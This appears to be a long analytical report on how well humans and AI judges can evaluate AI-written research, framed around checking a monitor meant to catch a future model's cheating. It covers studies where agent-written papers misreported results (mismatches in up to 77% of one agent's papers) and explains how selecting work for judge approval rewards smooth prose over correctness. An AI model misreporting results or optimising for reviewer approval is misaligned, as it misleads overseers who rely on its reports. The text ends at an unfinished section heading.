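The team tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

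The graders gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They complained of hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and hard-to-read writing. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had started with hypotheses similar to the graders' own, but the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests. Viet Nguyen, who graded the tables paper, objected that after a few signals failed, the agent concluded that no usable signal existed. That fault would matter more to the manager than the bad prose, since a company could act on such a conclusion.

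The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that either could have biased the verdicts. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, which they say could have shaped the design. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, members of the team say they would like "adversarial collaborators" to join future rounds.

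Some of the faults, such as both papers exceeding the conference's nine-page limit, did not depend on who graded the work. The agents could also use an AI reviewer that saw only the finished text and had no rival paper to defend. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the graders. But because every draft was poor, nobody could tell whether it recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

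A better-controlled version would have human researchers spend the same six days on the same question, and would give the graders all the answers without labels. The graders might still prefer their own approach, but that preference would apply equally to human and AI work. The current design can show in detail whether an agent made progress on a question and where it went wrong. But two papers are too few to show how often agents fail, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

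Knowing the source matters less when every paper has the same kind of source. Agents4Science, a conference held by Stanford University and the company Together AI in 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. One entrant was *Jr. AI Scientist*, a system built to extend existing papers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that the reviewers were AI systems too. An "AI-generated" label could not have favoured one submission over another. If all the papers on the manager's desk come from AI agents, hiding the label likewise does little for fairness between them, though it may still affect how strict her specialists are overall.

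### A hundred and seventeen papers

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which covers all 117 computer-science papers that three commercial coding agents wrote in 13 fields. An AI reviewer calibrated to ICLR's scale first scored the papers from their text alone. Papers by the best agent, Claude Code, averaged 5.45, compared with an average of 5.42 implied by the reviewer's scores for human submissions to ICLR 2025.

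That near-tie is less impressive than it sounds, because the same AI reviewer hardly distinguished human papers that ICLR had accepted from those it had rejected. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. A reviewer that separates the two groups so little will also make AI papers look close to both.

Scores were 0.4 to 0.9 points lower when AI reviewers could see the code and logs as well as the text, though some of the difference may have come from using different reviewers. Zhang and colleagues' own inspection is stronger evidence. They found that the reported results or settings did not match the experiments' files in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's. They concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

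The inspectors knew that machines had written everything, so their opinion of the papers' general quality is open to the same doubt as the verdicts in the shadow evaluations. That doubt doesn't apply to the mismatches, because knowing the author can't change whether a number in a paper agrees with the results file. A reader with only the text could not have found most of these errors, with or without knowing who wrote it.

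### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Judging ideas is harder than judging papers because the results don't exist yet. But somebody can later carry out an idea and see whether the judges were right, which isn't possible in most tests of judgment.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, took unusual care to hide which proposals were AI-generated. They paid 49 researchers to each write a proposal on a topic in language processing, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. All proposals followed one template, and a language model then rewrote them in a single style. Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

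Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews. They rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10) and somewhat more exciting. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and the overall scores were nearly equal.

The comparison was not quite even. Most of the human writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. The reviewers also didn't agree much with one another. On a measure where guessing gives 50%, their agreement was 56%, compared with 66% for NeurIPS reviewers judging finished papers. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) but barely with those for feasibility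 (0.10).

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, assigned at random within each researcher's chosen topics. The researchers were not told which ideas were AI-generated. Each spent about 100 hours on the project and submitted the code and a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results, also without knowing which ideas were AI-generated.

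| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on all four measures, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, that final gap could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not whether the human ideas were better.

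Si and colleagues looked in the reviews for an explanation of the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards, they saw that some methods hardly improved on simple alternatives, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs that few had mentioned before. Changes made during the experiments explain little of the drop. Six AI ideas had included expensive studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

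Luck probably explains part of why the AI ideas' scores fell 1.8 points more than the human ideas' scores. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored about half a point higher for expected effectiveness than AI ideas in general, and the human ideas they carried out had scored about a quarter of a point lower than human ideas in general. When luck has raised or lowered a group's first score, its second score tends to be closer to the average. This effect could account for up to about 0.8 of the 1.8 points, leaving at least a point unexplained.

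Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a newer model's ideas may hold up much better. The two studies' findings about the judges are less likely to become outdated. The judges were specialists reading in their own field, with the source hidden about as well as anyone has managed, and their first impressions were still a poor guide to how the work would turn out. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas that seemed more exciting at first even tended to end up less exciting.

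The manager has more evidence than those first reviewers had, because her paper includes results. But the claim she most needs to judge, that the monitor would catch a future model's cheating, is still a prediction. Her specialists have little more evidence for judging that claim than people reading a proposal would.

### Looking for copied ideas

The reviewers in the 2024 study had also missed plagiarism that they could have found. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and search for the original. Thirty-six were new proposals from Si and colleagues' system. The other 14 were examples that the makers of that system and of the AI Scientist had chosen to publish.

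The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. The authors confirmed these scores for 24% of the documents. The figure rises to 36% if it includes the cases where nobody could reach the authors.

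The confirmed cases included two of the four published examples from the 2024 study and three of the ten from the AI Scientist. One of the confirmed cases proposed a "resonance graph" for estimating how sure a language model is of its answers. An earlier paper had described the same thing as a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of the method corresponded too. Reviewers in the blind study had not spotted this, although in 80 of their 298 reviews they linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new.

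The instructions may have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. A bigger problem is that all 50 documents came from AI systems, so the study can't show whether people copy less. Researchers also reinvent old methods under new names, and an equally careful search of 50 human proposals would surely turn up some cases.

The study does show that what experts find depends on what they are asked to look for. The reviewers who scored novelty and the experts who searched for sources had similar training and read some of the same documents, but the second group knew that the documents were AI-generated and was looking for a particular fault. Hiding the author therefore has a drawback unrelated to reputation, because someone who knows that a language model wrote a paper can check for the mistakes that language models tend to make.

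The manager could get much of this benefit without revealing the author. She could ask her specialists to check every paper, whoever wrote it, for copied methods, invented references and numbers that don't add up. Copying itself wouldn't bother her much, since a monitor may work well even if somebody else thought of it first, but she could have every paper checked in the same way for the errors she does worry about.

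### Philosophical arguments

Some research consists of arguments rather than experiments. The best-known blind test with a philosopher involved Daniel Dennett, who wrote mostly about the mind. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 further on Dennett's writings, then asked the model and Dennett the same ten philosophical questions. As *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) recounts, participants saw Dennett's answer to each question beside four from the model and tried to pick out his. People with no background in philosophy did about as well as random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time, while 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time.

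The experts' knowledge clearly helped, but *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, notes that they did less well than expected. GPT-3 was also a weak model by current standards. Still, the experiment measured whether readers could recognise an author, not whether they could recognise a good argument. An expert who mistook the model's answer for Dennett's might have thought it was a bad answer but typical of him. One who chose correctly might have relied on the wording.

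An experimenter could measure quality by showing readers two unlabelled answers to the same philosophical or moral question and asking which is better argued. The answers would need to be in the same style, as the proposals were in the study of research ideas, or readers might choose the one with better prose.

Even then, a preference for the model's answer wouldn't show that its argument was right. A calm answer that covers every side may seem wise whatever its conclusion. Asking professional philosophers would help with some of this, but they disagree about many of the same questions.

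Somebody could spend 100 hours testing one of the research ideas in an experiment and discover that the first impression of it was wrong. Philosophical arguments and much of the conceptual work on AI safety can't be checked this way. If a flawed argument of this kind convinces the manager's specialists, they may not discover the mistake until the company has already relied on the argument.

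## AI systems as judges of research

The manager has only three specialists, and their time is expensive, while AI judges are cheap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) paid about 30 cents a paper for reviews from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that price, a hundred reviews of the monitor paper would cost the manager about $30. According to the argument's fourth premise, these reviews wouldn't solve her problem, because AI judges share the weakness of human readers.

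Researchers have tested AI judges on three tasks: predicting whether a human committee would accept a paper, writing a review that helps the author, and finding errors. A model can do well on one task and badly on another. The manager cares most about finding errors, but the best-known results are about predicting acceptance.

### Predicting human verdicts

The makers of the AI Scientist also built the Automated Reviewer to score the system's papers. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and follows the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. For each paper, it writes five separate reviews, each with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a provisional decision. The model then acts as area chair, reading the five reviews and writing a meta-review with a final decision to accept or reject.

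Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with the real ones at ICLR. To rule out memorised decisions, they looked separately at papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. They used the paired committees of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment as a human benchmark.

| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | Random decisions, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad papers accepted | 17% | 52% | 50% |
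| Good papers rejected | 52% | 17% | 48% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers that a judge accepts and the share of bad papers that it rejects. The Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the good papers but rejected only 48% of the bad ones, about the same share as a coin toss would. The human committee had the same balanced accuracy but was better at rejecting bad papers than at accepting good ones.

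If 100 papers in a pool of 1,000 are good, the human committee would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so 24% of its accepted papers would be good. The Automated Reviewer would accept 83 good papers and 468 bad ones, so its approval would raise the chance that a paper is good from 10% to only 15%. Its rejections are more informative than the committee's, since only 4% of the papers it rejects would be good, compared with 7% for the committee. It might be useful for thinning out a large pile before people read the rest.

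"Good" again means only that another committee accepted the paper. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of papers differ. ICLR had accepted 44% of the 2025 papers in the test, while the NeurIPS committees accepted about a quarter. The Automated Reviewer may be more lenient than people, in which case a stricter version would accept fewer bad papers but also fewer good ones. The published figures don't show how it would compare with people if it accepted papers at the same rate.

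Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beat the human committee on the F1 score, which combines the share of good papers that a judge accepts with the share of its accepted papers that are good. It scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers, and the committee scored 0.49 at NeurIPS. But F1 rises when a pool contains more good papers, and a judge that accepted all of the 2025 papers would have scored 0.61.

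Newer models predict reviewers' opinions fairly well. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference made its decisions, and estimate where each paper ranked among all the submissions. Guo then compared a model's estimates and a third human reviewer's scores with the average score of two other human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5's estimates correlated with the average at 0.44, and the third reviewer's scores at 0.23. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 0.32 and 0.14. Chance could explain these differences, but the models seem to rank papers at least about as well as another human reviewer.

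The models' recommendations to accept or reject were less informative. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol recommended rejecting 16 of the 20 award-winning papers that it didn't recognise.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) found a similar limit with 300 papers from ICLR 2026. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all gave higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones. Unlike the human scores, none of the models' scores separated the papers ICLR chose for talks from those it accepted only as posters. The human scores had an unfair advantage, because ICLR had used them to help choose the talks. Since the NeurIPS committees barely agreed on which papers were outstanding, a model that fails to reproduce such choices may be overlooking little real difference in quality.

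### Why matching human reviewers is a weak standard

All of these tests treat the human verdict as the right answer. An earlier example supposed that reviewers' shared opinions account for 0.34 of the variation in their scores, with 0.24 due to correctness and 0.10 to smooth prose. We can use these invented figures to calculate how well different judges would match a single human review. If a judge has no random noise of its own, its correlation with that review is the square root of the share of the variation it captures.

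| What the judge responds to | Correlation with one human review |
|---|---|
| Smooth prose only | 0.32 |
| The same things as a human reviewer, with a human reviewer's noise | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | 0.49 |
| Correctness and smooth prose, weighted as humans weight them | 0.58 |

An AI judge that ignored correctness altogether would match a human reviewer almost as well as another human does. A developer who chose between AI judges by how well they predicted human verdicts would wrongly reject a perfect judge of correctness for one that also favored smooth prose, as the reviewers do.

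Average scores are an even weaker test. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) points out that a judge may match the reviewers' average score without putting the papers in a similar order. According to Guo, adding guidance for area chairs to the models' instructions in that study cut their average distance from human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, but hardly improved their ability to tell papers apart. The correlation between the models' and reviewers' rankings rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

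Language models may have influenced the human verdicts too. Guo cites a survey at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, in which 22.5% of reviewers forbidden to use language models said they had used one anyway.

### Whether an AI judge repeats its verdict

Repeating a review is an easy way to measure an AI judge's reliability. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for only about a third.

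Voss calls this a failure at the most basic task of a reviewer, which seems too harsh. A model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would still give ten identical scores to only a little over half of the papers. In the Auckland study, all ten scores were within one point for at least 91.5% of papers. Two human reviewers of the same paper often differ by more than one point.

Some models score papers much less consistently than others. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), models scored each of ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of the repeated scores was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaging several runs would not correct a judge that is consistently too lenient. In an example from *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a model rated 230 papers from their abstracts.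 Its agreement with the real decisions, measured by kappa, was about 0.05 whether the researchers used one run or averaged five.

Replacing a model with its successor can change verdicts far more than asking the same model twice. In Guo's tests on 183 randomly chosen submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) recommended accepting 62%, while Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) recommended accepting 10%. Google's models showed a similar drop, from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Neither newer model recommended accepting a paper that its predecessor had rejected. Telling both Claude models that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions didn't eliminate the difference between them.

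The two Claude versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a smaller set. Much of the change came from their written criticisms. The later version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier one. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these against the papers and found support for 83% of the later version's points and 87% of the earlier version's, so most of the extra faults the later version listed were real.

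A company that relied on every paper Claude Opus accepted would have changed its standards drastically within seven months without meaning to. Guo recommends checking any cut-off against human decisions whenever the model changes. That would keep the acceptance rate steady but also carry over the human reviewers' mistakes.

### Writing useful reviews

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of AI reviewers. It compares AI reviews with human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to help authors improve a draft before journal submission. Most other comparisons use ordinary reviews by busy volunteers. The study covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they had received as high or very high quality.

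King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper twice, first with the human reviewers' guidelines and then with instructions written for an AI and access to web search. They then had GPT-5.5 compare the AI and human reviews, choosing a model from a different company so that it would not be assessing its own model family's work. To stop the judge from adjusting its criteria to suit one review, they had it decide which topics mattered for each paper before it saw either review. Former journal editors also compared a sample of the reviews without knowing which were AI-generated.

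The AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on every criterion. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that both the AI judge and the editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. Because AI judges often favour machine prose, King and Worthington also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the papers and found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and invented no sources.

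The result is hard to dismiss as one model favouring another, because the editors agreed with it. But rapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive and constructive, and tells them not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. The study therefore compares advice to authors, which is not the service the manager needs. King and Worthington did not measure whether the advice improved the papers. Comparing two reviews also cannot reveal an error that both reviewers missed.

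Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists with the relevant expertise to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging each criticism separately on whether it was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A reviewing agent running on GPT-5.2 met all three standards with 60% of its criticisms, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

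That comparison favours the AI somewhat. Kim and colleagues allowed the AI reviewers at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers made nearly nine on average. A reviewer who lists only the most serious problems will have a higher share of important criticisms than one who also mentions small ones. Even so, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans, unlike the AI reviewers in King and Worthington's study. King and Worthington used a newer model and different papers, and either could explain the difference.

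Earlier in 2026, two studies of medical journals also reached opposite conclusions. King and Worthington cite one in which human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

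Conferences have reasons to use AI reviews whether or not they are better than human ones. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the AAAI conference, a large meeting on artificial intelligence, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. The conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. King and Worthington call this the largest deployment so far, and it shows that AI can review papers on that scale.

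### Finding errors

Planting known errors in papers makes it possible to test reviewers without treating anyone's opinion as the right answer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to insert 357 errors into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term in an equation, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. Twelve reviewing systems then reviewed both the altered papers and clean copies, which were included to measure how often the systems raised false alarms.

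The choice of model made the largest difference. When asked in one sentence to referee the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, runs code to check numbers and retrieves cited papers. It found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did about as well in machine learning, finding 81.1%. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they raised in clean copies were false alarms.

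One of the twelve systems, OpenReviewer, was a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. It found less than 3% of the errors in either field. Its size may be the main reason, but training it to write like a conference reviewer clearly hadn't taught it to find errors.

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for the models, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure and every excluded participant. A careful reader should then have asked whether the researchers had left out inconvenient results, but no system did.

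The *British Medical Journal* reviewers in the earlier trials found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, so the best 2026 models seem to do much better. The comparison is imperfect because the papers and errors were different, and because in both newer studies AI models also judged whether a review had spotted an error. Still, a model has an advantage over an unpaid reviewer who skips the equations, so the claim that AI judges share human weaknesses is too strong for errors that a reader can find by checking one part of a text against another.

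Models are better at finding problems in a paper's formal results than at noticing when it claims more than its evidence supports. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a test on 200 papers with 717 known problems. The average model found 50% of the problems in formal results but only 35% of the exaggerated claims in the prose. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eleven models, found 77.4% of all the problems but described only 42.0% of them correctly, including how serious they were.

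Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested this kind of reasoning by altering papers so that their results, interpretations and claims no longer fitted together. The flaws had no significant effect on reviews by a range of AI systems. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 of the altered papers to test newer systems. The best mentioned the planted flaw in 27% of the papers. The Automated Reviewer, the AI Scientist's reviewing system, did so in 21% when running on Qwen3.5-397B. It ran on a different model when it matched human committees on balanced accuracy, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they show that a reviewing method can predict decisions about as well as people do and still miss most flaws of this kind.

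The monitor paper is most likely to mislead the manager in the same way, since its numbers may all be correct while its conclusion claims more than they support. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers can approve even fabricated papers.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A hundred cheap judges would help the manager if their mistakes were independent. Running the same model again adds little. When Litvak ran the same models three times, the repeat runs found no additional errors. Models from different companies might seem more promising because their developers train them separately.

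*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 conference submissions. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But eight models together were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers'. When the models read the authors' replies and discussed the papers, their scores moved together and they kept the errors they shared. Mueller tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None made the models independent while also improving their scores.

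*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by AI agents, cites a similar result, in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. A standard formula shows why adding more would hardly help. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, then *n* judges are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, *ρ* must be about 0.44. With that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth 2.3, and no number of them would be worth more. The manager's $30 would buy her very little beyond what the first few reviews had told her.

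Mueller counts any departure from the human scores as an error. If all eight models gave lower scores because of a real flaw that the human reviewers had missed, those scores would also count as shared errors. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect correct judgments by the models.

Tests with planted errors don't have this problem, and they also show models missing the same errors. If Litvak's eleven systems had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed the same error about once in 6,500 errors. They did so seven times in 100. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, which explains some of the overlap. In the *K2-Horizon* test, too, all eleven models missed the same 72 of the 717 problems.

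Kim and colleagues found that models also notice the same things more often than humans do. Two AI reviewers of a paper overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Editors' choice of reviewers may explain some of the variety among humans. But human reviewers had not made about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms. The first AI reviewer added to a human panel may therefore help more than the second.

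Mueller and Litvak combined their systems' results differently, which is why their findings may seem to conflict. Mueller averaged scores, and averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most of the judges share. Litvak counted an error as caught if any one system mentioned it, so a model that noticed something unusual could add to the total even when the other ten had missed it. Pooling the systems this way raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93.

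Pooling criticisms gives somebody more to read. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, with many duplicates. He did not measure how many were wrong. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the newest models take many of their criticisms from deep in a paper's appendix. Human reviewers may never read that far, so some of these criticisms may be valuable, but a serious problem could also get lost among dozens of small ones.

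### Finding a fault and deciding how much it matters

The results on AI reviewers seem contradictory partly because models are better at finding faults than at judging how much they matter. Guo gives the example of a paper that won an award at ICML 2026. Four leading models all noticed the same discrepancy between its abstract and a later section, but they disagreed about whether it should count against acceptance. On a scale from 1 to 4, two gave the paper a 4, one gave it a 3 and one a 2.

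An author who receives ten criticisms can use the eight good ones and ignore the other two, so a model that finds faults well will do well in a study of how useful reviews are. Missing an eleventh fault does the author little harm, but it matters much more to the manager if that fault is the reason the monitor doesn't work. The same review could therefore deserve the praise it gets from King and Worthington's editors and still be a poor reason to rely on a result.

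The age of the models explains some of the remaining differences. The Automated Reviewer ran on a model from 2025, and by November 2026 newer models were stricter and found more errors. AI judges can therefore become less lenient with new versions, and results from one version may be a poor guide to the next. It is less clear that newer models are becoming more independent of one another, since Mueller's panels included recent models such as Kimi K3.

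The manager could ask models from two or three companies to list the faults in the monitor paper, then pay her specialists to check the serious ones and decide what they mean. Listing faults is the task the models do best, and it would spare the specialists some tedious checking. But an empty list would not show that the result is sound. In Litvak's test, the errors that every system missed were omissions, and the monitor paper would have the same kind of error if the agents had left out their failed runs.

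## Why research optimised for approval is harder to judge

The agents may have written a hundred versions of the monitor paper, scored them with an AI judge and sent the manager the one it rated highest. Their developer may also have trained the model on people's ratings of its earlier answers. Either way, judges' approval would have shaped the paper before the manager's specialists read it. The argument's fifth premise is that AI work is selected for approval, so its errors are concentrated where judges are bad at catching them.

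Human authors write to please reviewers too, so what matters is whether AI systems face stronger or less visible pressure.

### Picking the best of a hundred papers

In a simple model of selection alone, a judge's score equals a paper's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The reliability R is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, so the standard deviation of scores is 1 ÷ √R times that of quality.

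Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The best-scoring of n papers then has an average score of m ÷ √R. On average, only a fraction R of a paper's lead in score reflects quality, so the winner's expected quality is

R × m ÷ √R = √R × m

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for m, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to about 2.5 when n is 100. With R at 0.34, the average for journal reviewers, the results are:

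| Papers to choose from | Quality of a perfect judge's pick | Quality of the noisy judge's pick | Score the noisy judge gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

A noisy but unbiased judge still helps a lot. The paper it picks from 100 is better than about 93% of them but, taken at face value, its score would place it at about one in 100,000. An AI system that picks the best of 100 drafts submits a better paper than a human author who picks the best of three, but the paper's score is also more exaggerated.

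*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this exaggeration. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for a task, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most rewrites after the first made performance worse, so there were many chances for a worse rewrite to score higher by luck and be kept.

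Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the exaggeration on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The manager can similarly ask specialists who had no part in choosing the paper to score it, since their scores won't include the luck that made it win.

### Biased and heavy-tailed errors

Fresh readers don't correct for a taste they share with the first judge. In the earlier invented example, correctness accounted for 24% of the variation in a single review's score and smooth prose for 10%. If a judge with those tastes picks the best of 100 papers, the winner is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for correctness and 0.8 above it for smoothness. Fresh readers will like its prose too, but it is still more likely than the average paper to be correct, so a fixed bias of this kind weakens selection for correctness but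 doesn't reverse it.

Rare but very large errors can do more damage than normally distributed ones. Normally distributed errors are seldom extreme, so a paper with a very high score is usually good as well as lucky. Heavy-tailed errors are extreme more often. For example, a bug that leaks the test answers to the monitor could produce a near-perfect result from a worthless method. If such bugs are common enough, a near-perfect result is more likely to come from a bug than from an excellent monitor.

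Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of this. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, then raising the score a paper must reach eventually brings the average quality of the accepted papers back to that of the whole pool. With light-tailed errors, that average keeps rising. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, add a case in between, where the errors follow a Laplace distribution and the benefit of a larger pool levels off. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) argues that with some heavy-tailed errors, the score can even become negatively correlated with quality.

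Selection can also backfire when errors are normally distributed, if they are larger for poor work. This could happen in research because a real method limits how good an honest result can be, while an author can make an invented result as impressive as they like. Suppose half the papers in a pool are sound and half are flawed. The sound papers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the flawed papers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.

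| Score | Chance that a paper with this score is sound |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 14% |

Sound papers score higher on average, but most of the highest scores go to flawed ones. Choosing the top-scoring paper from a large enough pool would be worse than choosing one at random.

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 13 reward models, which are trained to predict how people would judge an answer. Each model scored 32 answers per question on five kinds of task with checkable solutions. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. In the worst of these, the highest-scoring of the 32 answers was correct 17 percentage points less often than one picked at random.

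So picking the top-scoring answer usually helped, at least with pools of 32. But nobody had trained the systems that wrote these answers to score well with the reward models in the test. Such training changes the papers themselves, and a system may learn to write smooth prose more easily than to do correct research. Suppose a reviewer with the tastes described above accepts any paper that reaches a fixed score, and 25% of ordinary papers reach it. If a system learns to write every paper three standard deviations more smoothly, 61% of its papers will pass, though none will be more correct than before.

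### Models trained on approval

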